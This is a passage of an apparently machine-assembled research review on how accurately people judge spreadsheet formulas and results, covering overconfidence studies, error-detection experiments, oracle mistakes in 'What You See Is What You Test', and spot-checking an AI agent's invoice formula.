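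Panko also asked the students in the second experiment for the chance of an error in a single cell, and their average answer was 12.5%. The model solutions had 42 cells for the cooker task and 25 for the wall. If errors are independent, a 12.5% risk per cell makes at least one error 99.6% likely in the cooker spreadsheet and 96.5% likely in the wall spreadsheet. The 30% to 50% the students gave for whole spreadsheets would be consistent with a risk of only 1% or 2% per cell.

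The students' 12.5% guess for single cells was oddly pessimistic, since measured cell error rates are mostly well below it, yet they were overconfident about whole spreadsheets. This suggests that quoting cell error rates won't worry people much, because they already assume something worse. The failure rate for a whole task, which the warning gave, seems better to quote. The warning barely changed the guesses about single cells.

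### What feedback can and cannot do

Panko most emphasises how rarely spreadsheet authors get feedback. Research on experts in other fields suggests that experience alone does not make people well calibrated. Blackjack dealers deal thousands of hands without needing to analyse the results, and they judge the game's odds no better than anyone else. Expert bridge players, who see how each hand turned out and analyse it in detail, are well calibrated. Most spreadsheet authors are more like the dealers, because when they finish a spreadsheet that looks fine, usually nobody inspects it and reports back. Discover reported on a survey by Ghada AlTarawneh and Simon Thorne of 17 researchers at a neuroscience centre, in which only 20% said that colleagues checked their spreadsheets. The sample is tiny and comes from one workplace, but the people there were trained to scrutinise evidence.

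The feedback that authors do get can discourage them from checking their work. Skipping a check always saves time immediately, while embarrassment over a discovered error is rare and may come months later or fall on someone else.

In general psychology experiments, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when researchers told them after each question whether they were right, or gave them five deceptively difficult problems and then told them they had failed. Panko's warning was weaker feedback, since it told students only how other people had done. Panko's *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* describes a closer test, Justin Goo's 2002 doctoral thesis at Hawaii, which examined feedback in spreadsheet development. Overconfidence fell somewhat, but errors did not fall significantly.

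Rutherford (2016), in *Calibration of Confidence Judgments in Elementary Mathematics*, summarizes earlier research on school mathematics as showing a similar pattern, in which training can improve calibration, often without improving achievement. This shouldn't be very surprising, since learning that you are often wrong does not teach you how to write the formula. It could still help if it made people check their work more, or ask a colleague to, but Panko's experiment could not measure whether the students tested their later spreadsheets more thoroughly.

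### Would office workers be as overconfident?

The participants in both experiments were undergraduates, who earned extra credit and built spreadsheets that nobody would use. Panko replies by citing the wall-task comparison of undergraduates with experienced business students, but that comparison measured their errors, not how sure they were. An office worker who produces the same report every month, and hears from the sales team whenever it is wrong, gets some of the feedback that the students lacked. But *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Gruschke and Jørgensen, cites earlier studies in which professional software developers were overconfident about the accuracy of their effort estimates.

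Two experiments in Wales gave opposite results on whether students are overconfident about their formulas. In *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement to reduce risk* (Thorne, Ball and Lawson, 2008), 57 students wrote formulas to turn exam marks into grades. They got 80% of their answers wrong and were overconfident. In *Concerning the feasibility of example-driven modelling techniques* (Thorne, Ball and Lawson, 2008), postgraduates did similar tasks. Those who wrote formulas got between 30% and 66% right, depending on the task, and were mostly underconfident.

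The hard-easy effect could explain part of the difference, because the second group did better. The measure is also flawed. It averages students' ratings of their confidence and of how easy the task felt, both out of 5, and compares that average with an accuracy score. A formula with one mistake scores 4, so a student who gave two ratings of 3 would count as underconfident about a formula that was wrong. Because of this flaw, the second result is weak evidence against Panko's, and the first adds little in his favour.

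More recent work looks at how people rate their skills rather than how sure they are of one spreadsheet. *Cognitive biases in user experience and spreadsheet programming* (Máté, Kiss and Csernoch, 2025) compared students' self-assessments with their test results at the University of Debrecen in Hungary. Many students overestimated their ability in Excel, and the high achievers judged themselves more accurately.

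Takaki (2005), in *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors*, found that among highly confident people, those with high self-efficacy (belief in their own ability to do such tasks) made fewer errors than those with low self-efficacy. Confidence may therefore indicate accuracy to some extent, especially in people who also believe they are capable, even if the average person is overconfident. Takaki also had some participants think aloud as they worked, and saw very little testing.

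Two of Panko's experiments gave opposite results on whether people think others are more likely to make errors than they are. In the first, students thought others were more likely to have made errors, as psychologists would expect, but in the second they thought others were less likely to, and Panko had no explanation. The first result is weaker than the averages suggest, at least for students working alone. On average, they put the chance of an error at 18% for themselves and 22% for others, but the median was 10% for both.

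Panko has come to doubt how much overconfidence explains. For years he and others had given it as the reason organisations hardly test their spreadsheets despite overwhelming evidence of errors. In his later paper, he suggests that people who say a finished spreadsheet has no errors answer quickly and without basing their answer on a considered view of the risk. If so, the 18% was not a belief that guided anyone's checking.

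The second experiment also gives reason to doubt that overconfidence fully explains why people don't check their spreadsheets. The unwarned students put the chance of an error in their own work at nearly one in three, and anyone who believed that about a payroll spreadsheet would have ample reason to check it. People may also skip the check because testing is tedious and often nobody requires it.

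### Trusting a spreadsheet somebody else built

All the estimates so far come from people judging their own work or guessing about classmates whose spreadsheets they had not seen. Approvers judge somebody else's finished work, and the closest older evidence on that is a 1996 experiment by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson, which Panko describes in several papers. The researchers showed people four spreadsheets: a short and a long one with poor formatting, and a short and a long one with good formatting. People were modestly confident in three of them and much more confident in the long, well-formatted one. Panko does not give the ratings, so the size of the gap is unclear.

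People should be less confident in a longer spreadsheet, not more, since it has more places to go wrong. Panko suspects that people replace a hard question, whether the formulas are right, with an easier one. He has also suggested that people stop thinking about a spreadsheet when it is too big to check comfortably and neat enough to excuse not checking.

Someone who formats a long spreadsheet carefully may well have taken care over the formulas too, so in an office where people build everything by hand, careful formatting could be a sensible, if weak, clue that the formulas are right. The clue becomes weaker still when an agent does the formatting in seconds. A column of 400 neatly aligned amounts would look the same whether or not its formula accounted for paid invoices.

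The causes of overconfidence don't all apply equally to approvers. An approver doesn't remember writing the formula, so can't form the false impression of having made few slips in the same way. An approver also has no pride of authorship, which might make criticism easier. But someone who spots one wrong cell reference in a proposal and has the agent fix it could easily feel that the whole proposal has been properly checked, much as the ships' officers felt after a near miss, although none of these experiments tested this.

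Small risks of error accumulate over repeated approvals as well as over cells, regardless of who wrote the formula. Suppose an approver accepts 30 proposals a month and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each decision looks safe enough, but if the risks are independent, the chance of accepting at least one wrong proposal is 79%.

Approvers, like spreadsheet authors, will probably hear about only some of the errors they miss. A customer billed again for a paid invoice will probably complain, and the approver will hear about it. But a customer charged 2,200 instead of 2,100 because the agent applied the late fee twice may just pay, and the approver will have no reason to think the formula was wrong.

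## How many errors do people find when they read someone else's formulas?

Approvers judge formulas they did not write, so the most relevant older experiments are those where people check a spreadsheet someone else built. Panko pools nine such experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, and reports that checkers found an average of 60% of the errors.

Panko contrasts this 60% with the 95% to 99% accuracy people achieve when they write formulas. The comparison is a little unfair, since a checker who called every formula correct would also be right at least 95% of the time. But 60% is not unusual for checking. Proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, and programmers who inspect code on their own generally find a smaller share of errors than proofreaders do.

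### Planted errors and natural ones

In most of the experiments, researchers plant errors in a working spreadsheet and count how many of the errors participants find. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993), 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students checked six small spreadsheets with up to two errors in each. They missed nearly half of the errors, which the researchers considered simple and conspicuous.

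Howe and Simkin had 228 students check a workbook containing a construction company's payroll, office expenses and five-year projections. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid adapted the same workbook for 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students. Their participants had to correct each error, a stricter test than pointing it out. For a 2004 master's thesis, Anderson had 65 people with an average of 6.8 years' spreadsheet experience check a sheet in a simulated version of Excel.

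Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people make by accident. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using students' own mistakes in the cooker forecast from Panko's research. Each checker received one of 44 faulty spreadsheets and was told only that it might contain errors.

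| Experiment | Checkers | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 60 accountants and MBA students | Up to 12, planted | 55% |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 spreadsheet users | 15, planted | 37% |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | 43, planted | 67% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals | 42, planted | 72% (corrected) |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 34 students | 42, planted | 58% (corrected) |
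| Students' own mistakes, 2010 | 33 or 44 students (the paper gives both) | 97, natural | 56% |

The detection rate for natural errors is close to the pooled average, so planting errors does not seem to distort the overall rate much. The spread from 37% to 72% could come from differences in the people, the errors or the instructions, and there is some evidence for each.

### Does experience help?

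Galletta and colleagues' experiment tested the effects of spreadsheet expertise and accounting expertise separately. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding formula errors. Accountants found more of the accounting errors than the others did, though they were no faster. This is mildly encouraging for an approver who knows the business well but knows little about Excel, at least when the error concerns the business.

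Bishop and McDaid got a different result for formulas. Their professionals corrected 79% of the formula errors in an average of 28 minutes, while the students corrected 63% in an average of 36. The difference is statistically significant even on a test suited to small samples. Bishop and McDaid point out that Galletta's participants had rated their own spreadsheet expertise, so some of those counted as experts may not have been very skilled. But the two groups in the newer experiment also worked under different conditions, since the professionals had each agreed to take part and had no time limit, while the students did the exercise in a 60-minute class.

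Experience probably helps somewhat, but the professionals still left about a fifth of the formula errors in place. In Anderson's study, experienced users missed nearly two-thirds of the formula errors, which suggests that the kind of error matters at least as much as who is checking.

Instructions also affect how many errors people find. Howe and Simkin told their students that the spreadsheet might contain clerical errors, such as misspellings, and the students found 66% of them. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, most of the professionals thought such errors were irrelevant. The professionals corrected 17% of them, and the students corrected 11%.

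### Which errors people miss

In Anderson's study, detection rates varied widely between errors in the same spreadsheet. Panko gives the number of planted errors as 14, although the published table lists 15. Three were each found by fewer than 10% of checkers, and seven by fewer than 40%. Nobody found them all. Anderson also tested 11 auditing tools on the sheet. They averaged 27%, with partial credit for near misses, but did well on some errors that few people found.

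| Planted error (selection) | Found by people | Flagged by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula uses the wrong range | 57% | 9% |
| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a VLOOKUP, which finds a value in a table | 6% | 9% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

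A number stored as text is easy to miss because it can look the same as any other number, but Excel leaves it out of a sum. Software can test for this error directly. The low detection rate for VLOOKUP errors may mean that many checkers did not know the function well enough to see what was wrong.

More of Anderson's checkers found the omitted variable, at the top of the table, than any other error. This is surprising because Panko and others regard omissions as among the hardest errors to find. Panko has offered rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips in typing or pointing, 40% to 60% for errors in individual formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. Anderson's result for slips doesn't fit these rates either, since only 55% of the checkers found a mistyped cell reference.

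The most likely explanation for the omitted variable is that some omissions leave a clue elsewhere on the sheet. If a total adds up five of six cost lines, a reader can still see the sixth line and compare the formula with it. If the person who built a forecast never thought of a tax, the sheet may have no cell or label that would lead a reader to ask about it. Panko's zero is plausible for an omission like the missing tax, but much too low for one like the missing cost line.

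The invoice formula falls between these two cases. The status column is next to column F, so the reader can compare the formula with it. But most correct formulas don't use every column around them, so an unused column is only a weak sign of an error.

A similar difference appeared among the natural errors. People found 69% of execution errors, where the builder had the right plan but entered it wrongly, and 48% of planning errors, where the plan itself was wrong. A formula with a planning error may carry out the wrong plan correctly, so nothing in it looks out of place. There were only 16 execution errors, so the 21-point gap could be due to chance. But planning errors made up 84% of the total, so most of the errors were of the kind people found less often. Two checking programs, one of them Excel's own, usefully flagged errors in only 5 of 970 opportunities.

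Errors are also harder to see in long formulas. In Panko's inspection experiment, detection approached 90% only for mechanical errors in short formulas, and it was much lower for those in long ones. Concentrating on long formulas could still miss most errors, because most spreadsheets have many more short formulas and Panko expects most errors to be there.

### Which cells people open

In *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells their participants inspected. A macro in the workbook logged every cell a participant selected or edited, and a cell counted as inspected if the participant stayed on it for more than 0.3 seconds or changed it. They found that participants inspected formulas more than data, and totals and bottom-line figures more than other formulas. Participants paid less attention to formulas that displayed text than to those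 that displayed numbers.

In blocks of similar formulas, people typically opened the first cell, but far fewer opened the rest. The students skipped the later cells more than the professionals did. Skipping them saves time and is safe if every cell in the block holds the same formula. But the last cell of one row in the workbook held a typed 235,600 instead of the growth formula in the cells before it, and anyone who checked only the start of the row would have missed it.

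Participants who opened more cells corrected more errors, and the number of cells they opened accounted for about 64% of the variation in their scores. This is partly because correcting a cell counted as inspecting it. Careful people may also both open more cells and read them better, so the figure doesn't show how much an approver would gain from opening more cells.

Opening a cell was certainly not enough. One formula in the workbook was:

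`=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")`

A note on the spreadsheet gave the correct limit, 70,000. Nearly all the professionals opened this cell exactly twice, but only 38% corrected it, and none did so on the second visit. Among the students, 58% corrected it. There were too few professionals to conclude that students are better at such formulas. Bishop and McDaid offer the plausible explanation that the professionals may have understood the logic at a glance and not stopped to check the number.

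Another formula contained two errors. It was meant to copy a yearly expense figure from another sheet, but it referred to the wrong cell and multiplied the result by four, although the correct figure already covered the whole year. Here too, 38% of the professionals corrected the formula. Another 46% noticed something wrong but repaired it incorrectly, and two-thirds of those fixed the cell reference but left the multiplication in.

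Showing people the formulas may not help them much either. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students looked for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet that was presented in different ways. Students who could refer to the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers. Perhaps the errors were visible in the values, or perhaps the students made little use of the formulas. Students with printed sheets took longer but found more errors than those who worked only on screen, which is where approvers usually work.

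### Guessing, giving up and asking the author

These experiments measure how many errors people found but reveal less about how they tried to understand the sheet. In *Spreadsheet Comprehension*, Srinivasa Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon (2021) watched 15 people each work for about half an hour with unfamiliar spreadsheets they had received from others, nearly all for their jobs. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers classified what they were doing in each 20-second stretch of video.

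While trying to understand their spreadsheets, participants spent about 40% of their time looking for further information, such as where a number came from or what an abbreviation meant. Eight of the 15 spent time reading formulas in place. One of them, who worked in accounts at a property company, followed formulas that led to other formulas, sometimes lost her place, and called the process a "rabbit hole". She understood the result of a formula for investment returns but not how her colleague had reached it, and she eventually gave up.

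Others guessed at missing information. One participant decided from the size of the numbers that one column was in metres and another in kilograms, and added those units to the headings. The units may well have been right, but the next reader would have no way of knowing they were a guess. Another participant couldn't tell why a colleague had highlighted certain cells in yellow. In a third case, the spreadsheet's author had put essential information in an email instead of the spreadsheet.

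Twelve of the 15 eventually decided to ask the author questions. The sample is small and the tasks varied widely, so the proportions are only a rough guide. But these people had real reasons to understand their spreadsheets and usually knew the subject, and most still could not get everything they needed from the file.

One participant, who worked in finance, checked more systematically. He clicked through a block of cells to see whether the formula changed where it should not, then selected the cells and compared the sum in Excel's status bar with the total on the sheet. Both checks are useful, but the invoice column would pass them because its formula is the same in every row and the four amounts do add up to 4,440.

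### What a reader of the invoice formula would need to know

To see that the formula should use column E, a reader has to know that the column exists, that "Paid" means settled in full, and what column F is for. The sheet shows column E but may not explain "Paid". If the manager had wanted column F to show each invoice's total with its late fee, whether or not the customer had since paid, the formula would be correct. The manager asked for the amount owed, so the formula is wrong, but a reader who has only the workbook doesn't have that request.

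The reader should also check whether another part of the workbook already accounts for paid invoices. For example, a total at the bottom might add up only the unpaid ones. The total would then be correct, but row 4 would still show 840 for a customer who owes nothing.

When somebody double-clicks a formula, Excel highlights the cells the formula refers to. Participants in Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues' study relied on this heavily, but it would not help much here. In cell F2, Excel would highlight the date and the amount, which are both correct, but not the status.

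Panko advises inspectors to learn the requirements before they read any formulas, and notes that software inspections usually begin with a meeting where the author explains the requirements. Bishop and McDaid's results offer some support for this. Their instructions included company rules, such as which employees could receive overtime pay, and the professionals corrected 85% of the entries that broke the rules. But most of the same professionals missed the 70,000 limit, so written requirements don't guarantee that inspectors will catch an error.

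Even a reader who notices the unused column may struggle to show that it matters. Panko calls errors that are hard to prove "Cassandra errors", after the prophet whom nobody believed.

### What one checker leaves behind

Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 distinct formulas, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that it contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A checker who finds and correctly fixes 60% of the errors lowers the risk per formula from 2% to 0.8%. The chance that at least one error remains is then 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%.

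| Share of errors found | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 87% |
| 37% (Anderson's checkers) | 1.3 | 72% |
| 60% (Panko's average) | 0.8 | 55% |
| 72% (Bishop and McDaid's professionals) | 0.6 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 18% |

The checker removes more than half of the errors, but one checker working alone would have to find about 97% of the errors to reduce the chance of a remaining error to less than 5%. That is far more than the average in any of these experiments.

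Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes that errors occur independently. It also assumes that they are all equally easy to find, which is unrealistic given Anderson's results. Suppose instead that half the errors are slips, of which the checker finds 90%, and half are omissions, of which the checker finds 30%. The average is still 60%, and the chance that an error remains is still 55%, but seven out of eight remaining errors will be omissions. If instead half the checkers find 90% of all errors and the other half find 30%, the overall chance falls to about 47%. Most of that risk comes from the weaker checkers, who leave at least one error in about three-quarters of their spreadsheets.

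Finding errors should make a checker expect more of them. Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, propose a way to update the expected error rate during the check. A checker might start by expecting errors in 5% of formulas, with about as much confidence as if they had already seen five errors in 100. If three of the first seven formulas they read contain errors, the estimate rises to 8 in 107, or 7.5%. This calculation assumes the checker judges every formula correctly, which is optimistic. A checker who finds 60% of errors and reports three has probably missed another two.

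### Easier conditions than an approver's

Participants in the detection experiments knew their job was to look for errors and had no other task. An approver is usually trying to finish something else, such as the month's customer statements, and checking the formula delays it. Participants also found errors more often. Bishop and McDaid's workbook had 42 errors in three small, well-structured sheets, whereas an approver might read dozens of correct formulas before reaching a wrong one.

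The professionals spent nearly half an hour on those three sheets. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reports that software inspectors can read about 100 to 200 lines of code an hour before their detection rate drops sharply. If a formula takes about as long to read as a line of code, reading 100 formulas properly would take between 30 minutes and an hour. An agent could write them much faster, and an approver who used it to save time may be unwilling to spend an hour reading.

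Approvers have some advantages over the participants, many of whom were students checking the accounts of a fictional company. Approvers may know the customers, remember last month's figures, and have to deal with the complaints if a statement is wrong. Local knowledge could help especially with errors in business rules, as accounting knowledge did in Galletta's 1993 experiment.

None of the detection experiments measured how many errors people find when nobody has asked them to look. Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues' study comes closest, because most of its participants had come to use a spreadsheet and only a few to review one. Eleven of the 15 checked at least some data or formulas. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the study has no detection rate. However, one participant misremembered where a block of data ended, wrote formulas that referred to row 168 instead of 167, and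 carried on with the wrong results without noticing.

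## Can people tell a wrong result by looking at it?

Many approvers will look at the numbers a proposal produces and never open the formulas. Most of the managers Caulkins and colleagues interviewed seem to have worked this way. One of them said, "Formulas are only examined in depth if there's a reason," and the reason was usually a figure that looked wrong. A formula whose results look right may therefore never be read. A significant minority of the managers were content with informal checks because they trusted the "human in the loop" to notice any gross error.

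In software engineering, an oracle is the person or mechanism that decides whether a value is correct. In office work the oracle is usually the user, and an oracle mistake means judging a wrong value right or a right value wrong. *First, Debug the Test Oracle* (2015) warns that professional testers and programmers also face a high risk of oracle mistakes, because they still rely heavily on human judgement. The main measurements of spreadsheet users' oracle mistakes come from researchers at Oregon State University and their colleagues, who had built a testing method that depended on users' judgements and needed to know how accurate those judgements were.

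### How What You See Is What You Test works

The method is called What You See Is What You Test. The researchers built it into Forms/3, an experimental spreadsheet language whose cells have names and can be placed anywhere on the screen. *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the method with a sheet that calculates students' grades.

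Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, meaning untested. When the teacher notices that a value, such as a student's course average, is right, she ticks a box in the cell. The system counts the tick as a successful test of that cell and of every formula that fed it, because the course average would probably be wrong if the quiz average behind it were wrong. The borders of these cells move from red through purple towards blue, and an indicator shows how much of the spreadsheet her ticks have covered.

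The system counts links between cells, where each link runs from a cell to a place where another formula uses it. A formula with an IF has links in both branches, and one tick tests only the branch that produced the current value. The border turns fully blue once ticked values have exercised every link. If the teacher can't think of inputs that would reach the other branch, the Help Me Test feature searches for some, and she judges the results.

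When she sees a wrong value, she puts a cross in the box instead. The system then shades every formula cell that could have contributed to that value, using darker shading where a fault seems more likely. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel, 2005) compared three rules for choosing the shade. The simplest adds up the crosses and ticks to which a cell has contributed, with two ticks needed to cancel one cross. Another also ignores some marks when a different mark lies between them and the cell. The third, which requires the least computation, uses only the cells that refer directly to the suspect cell.

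Cook and colleagues report two controlled experiments in which people with the ticks and borders tested a spreadsheet more thoroughly and made more correct changes to it than people without them. The participants were mostly second- and third-year business students. The shading seems to help too. In one study that Ko and colleagues describe, people with the shading focused mostly on the darkest cells and found more of the bugs than people without it. But people who follow the shading will also follow it when their own mistaken marks have shaded the wrong cells.

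### What a mistaken tick does

Suppose such a system contained the invoice column, which adds a 5% fee after 30 days but has no condition for paid invoices. The sheet has three invoices and a total.

| Status | Age | Amount | Formula shows | Really owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 10 days | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Unpaid | 45 days | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| Paid | 60 days | $400 | $420 | $0 |
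| Total | | $1,600 | $1,670 | $1,250 |

A total of $1,670 looks reasonable for invoices of $1,600 plus some late fees, so the office worker ticks it. The system counts that as a successful test of all three cells above, including the one that shows $420 for a customer who owes nothing. The border of that cell turns bluer. If the worker later spots the $420 and crosses it, the cell has one cross and one tick. Under the simple counting rule, one more mistaken tick, perhaps on a cell that divides the total by the number of customers, would cancel the correct cross.

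The borders can mislead even when every tick is right. The formula has one branch with the fee and one without, and ticking the $200 and the $1,050, which are both correct, tests both branches. Because the method can treat copies of a formula as a group, those two ticks could turn the entire column blue. The formula has no link to the status column, so no red border would remain to suggest trying a paid invoice. Help Me Test would not help either, since it looks for untried paths through existing formulas, so a paid invoice would get tested only if somebody happened to look at one.

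### How often people misjudge values

Ruthruff and colleagues had 20 students with no programming experience test and correct two spreadsheets. They adapted one, a gradebook, from an instructor's real Excel file and based the other on a description of a real company's payroll. Each contained five mistakes that other end users had made when filling in the formulas, including at least one mechanical error, one logic error and one omission. The students had 20 minutes for the gradebook and 30 for the payroll.

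| Spreadsheet | Ticks that were on wrong values | Crosses that were on right values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradebook | 8.99% | 5.95% |
| Payroll | 20.62% | 3.33% |

The researchers meant the payroll to be harder. It was larger, with more logic errors and more complicated dependencies between formulas. The share of ticks that were wrong more than doubled, but the share of crosses that were wrong did not rise. One plausible explanation is that people assume a payroll figure is right when they can't work out what it should be. That would be a problem for approvers, who may well use agents mostly for calculations they would find hard to do themselves.

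Ruthruff and colleagues also state that mistakes made up just under 25% of all the tests, and *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging* (Ruthruff and Burnett, 2005) repeats the figure. If the separate rates are correct, this figure is too high, because a combined rate can't exceed the highest of them, 20.62%. Somebody seems to have added the two payroll rates together, which gives 23.95%.

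*Garbage in, garbage out?*, by Phalgune and colleagues, focuses on oracle mistakes, which are users' wrong judgements about whether a value is correct. Across this study and two by Ruthruff's group, Ko and colleagues report that 5% to 23% of users' judgements were wrong. In all three studies, people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Ko and colleagues conclude that a testing tool should give more weight to a cross, which marks a value as wrong, than to a tick, which marks it as right. Phalgune and colleagues tried this and found that it significantly improved the tool's feedback.

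A fairly small number of mistakes can affect many debugging sessions. In Ruthruff and colleagues' experiment, 74% of sessions (apparently 23 out of 31) involved at least one mistaken mark. A session ran from a user's first cross until the user tried to fix something. To see how the mistakes affected the shading, the researchers applied each version of it to everyone's marks and measured how much darker it made the faulty cells than the correct ones.

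With the simple counting rule and the best of the colour scales tested, the faulty cells in the gradebook were on average 0.27 steps darker than the correct ones. In the 13 sessions with a mistake, they were 0.11 steps lighter, so the shading was slightly misleading. This implies that they were roughly 1.3 steps darker in the other five sessions. The two more elaborate rules were less affected, with the faulty cells nearly 0.8 steps darker across all sessions and about 0.6 steps darker in those with a mistake. On the payroll, though, the counting rule did no worse in the sessions with mistakes. All these groups are tiny and the results within them vary widely, so the gradebook figures are suggestive at best.

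They also describe the shading, not how many faults people found. For that, Ruthruff and Burnett cite an earlier study of theirs in which only 4.3% of judgements were wrong, yet the mistakes affected the success of 60% of participants. Both figures can be true because someone who makes 20 judgements, each with a 4.3% chance of being wrong, has a 58% chance of making at least one mistake.

### From mistaken ticks to accepted errors

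In the payroll result, 20.62% of the values that people ticked were wrong. The share that matters for approval is a different one, the share of wrong values that people ticked. It can be much higher, depending on how many ticks people made for every cross.

Suppose people made four ticks for every cross. Out of 100 marks, 80 would be ticks, about 16.5 of them on wrong values, and 20 would be crosses, about 19.3 of them on wrong values. People would then have accepted about 16.5 of the 35.8 wrong values they judged, or 46%.

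| Ticks for every cross | Wrong values accepted | Right values rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 46% | 1% |
| 9 | 66% | 0.5% |

Almost all the debugging sessions had no more than two crosses, so there were probably many more ticks than crosses. If so, the students accepted about half of the wrong values they judged. This rough guess isn't far from the 40% or so of errors that people miss when they read formulas.

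The advice to give crosses more weight suited these spreadsheets because so many of their values were wrong. By the same arithmetic, a cross is weaker evidence when errors are rarer. If someone who accepts 46% of wrong values and rejects 1% of right ones checked 1,000 values, of which only 20 were wrong, they would cross about 11 wrong values and 10 right ones. Nearly half of their objections would be false alarms. An office worker's objection to an agent's figure would therefore be weaker evidence of an error than a student's cross on the payroll sheet, but it would still be well worth following up, since looking into 21 cells is not much work.

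### Spot checks on the invoice column

An approver in a hurry is more likely to check a handful of the 400 amounts in column F than all of them. Suppose 5% of the rows are paid invoices, and these 20 rows show an amount where they should show zero. Each row picked at random has a 95% chance of being right, so an approver who checks five has a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, chance of seeing at least one wrong amount.

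| Rows checked at random | Chance of meeting a wrong amount |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

An approver may also see a wrong amount without recognising it. The $420 looks like any other invoice with a late fee unless the approver glances at the status column or remembers the payment. If the approver recognises half of the wrong amounts they see, five spot checks have only about a 12% chance of exposing the fault.

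Spot checks are seldom random. People tend to look at the top of a column, so the sort order can make an error easier or harder to find. If the newest invoices come first, the top rows will mostly be recent and unpaid, and the formula gets those right. If the oldest come first, the top rows are more likely to include paid invoices, where the error can show.

Choosing rows because they differ works much better. An approver who picks one paid and one unpaid invoice on each side of the 30-day mark checks four rows and is certain to encounter the fault. The approver doesn't need to suspect the formula, only to notice that the status column has two kinds of entry. Alternatively, the approver could change one status from "Unpaid" to "Paid" and see whether the amount changes. It wouldn't, and that is much easier to notice than a $420 in a column of similar numbers. One of the people Caulkins and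 colleagues interviewed had inherited a model whose page of assumptions had no connection to the model itself. Changing an assumption would have revealed this, whereas looking at the results would not.

### When a wrong total stands out

An approver who checks no rows will probably still look at the total. *Detecting Errors in Spreadsheets* (2008) says that this sort of plausibility test relies on the user's gut feeling for a number's meaningful limits. Whether it catches an error depends mostly on how large the error is compared with how much the number usually varies.

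Suppose the 380 unpaid invoices come to $228,000, and the 20 paid ones wrongly add $420 each. The total is then $236,400, which is 3.7% too high. If the amount owed normally rises or falls by 10% from one month to the next, even someone who remembers last month's figure has no reason to object. But if one of the paid invoices was for $80,000, it adds $84,000 with its late fee. The total is then more than a third too high, which should surprise anyone who knows the business. Most of the errors that Powell and colleagues could measure changed a result by less than 10%, so the first case is probably more typical.

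Business knowledge helps most when checking individual rows. A bookkeeper who remembers that a customer has paid could catch the error in the column but miss it in the total, which doesn't show individual customers. Caulkins and colleagues make a similar point about errors in how a spreadsheet models the business, including omissions. Finding them takes knowledge of the business, and a review of the spreadsheet's internal logic can't detect them. Someone who checks only values may therefore catch errors that someone reading formulas would miss. When a formula lacks a condition, the best clue may be an impossible balance for a customer the reviewer knows.

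Familiarity can also mislead the approver. If the same formula produced last month's total, that total was too high as well, so the two months will agree. Several analysts told Caulkins and colleagues that they were certain their spreadsheets had no errors because they had used them successfully many times. Past use is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If nobody compares the total with anything, it could stay 3.7% too high for years.

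A new calculation may have no earlier figure to compare against. People often ask for a number because they don't know it, so they can judge little beyond whether it has a plausible number of digits. Ko and colleagues note that Excel tends to produce output even when a spreadsheet contains errors, and that showing people values immediately, with no sign of whether they are correct, makes them significantly more overconfident. Caulkins and colleagues suggest that figures in a spreadsheet can seem free from error, so people review them less critically than they would elsewhere.

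Approvers who rely on gut feeling can also reject a correct total. For example, the amount owed may jump in the first month of a new late fee, and an approver who has forgotten the fee might ask the agent to change a correct formula.

An approver who rightly distrusts the total still has to find out why it is wrong. In *Spreadsheet Debugging* (2008), Ayalew and Mittermeir propose having software flag values outside an expected range, but they point out that the cell with the wrong value is not necessarily the one with the fault. The total of the invoice column is a plain SUM over the right rows, so an approver who opened that cell would find a correct formula. The range check would not find the fault either, because a balance of $420 on a $400 invoice falls within any sensible range unless somebody has set the range for paid invoices to zero, and anyone who thought to do that would already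 have found the missing condition.

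## Are automations and data operations any easier to judge than formulas?

An approver can check a proposed formula against the numbers it produces. An automation is a stored rule, macro or script that runs later without a new request, so it has usually produced nothing to check when the approver has to decide. A data operation, such as a query or a merge, produces a result the approver can inspect, but the result doesn't show any rows that were lost.

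Most research on how people understand automations concerns trigger-action rules, which take the form "if this happens, then do that". Examples include a mail rule that files one client's messages and the rules people set up on IFTTT, Zapier and Microsoft Flow to link separate online services. Researchers have mostly tested such rules in imaginary smart homes with lights, locks and thermostats. Office rules follow the same logic, though office workers know their own procedures better than survey participants know an imaginary house.

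### A moment or a condition

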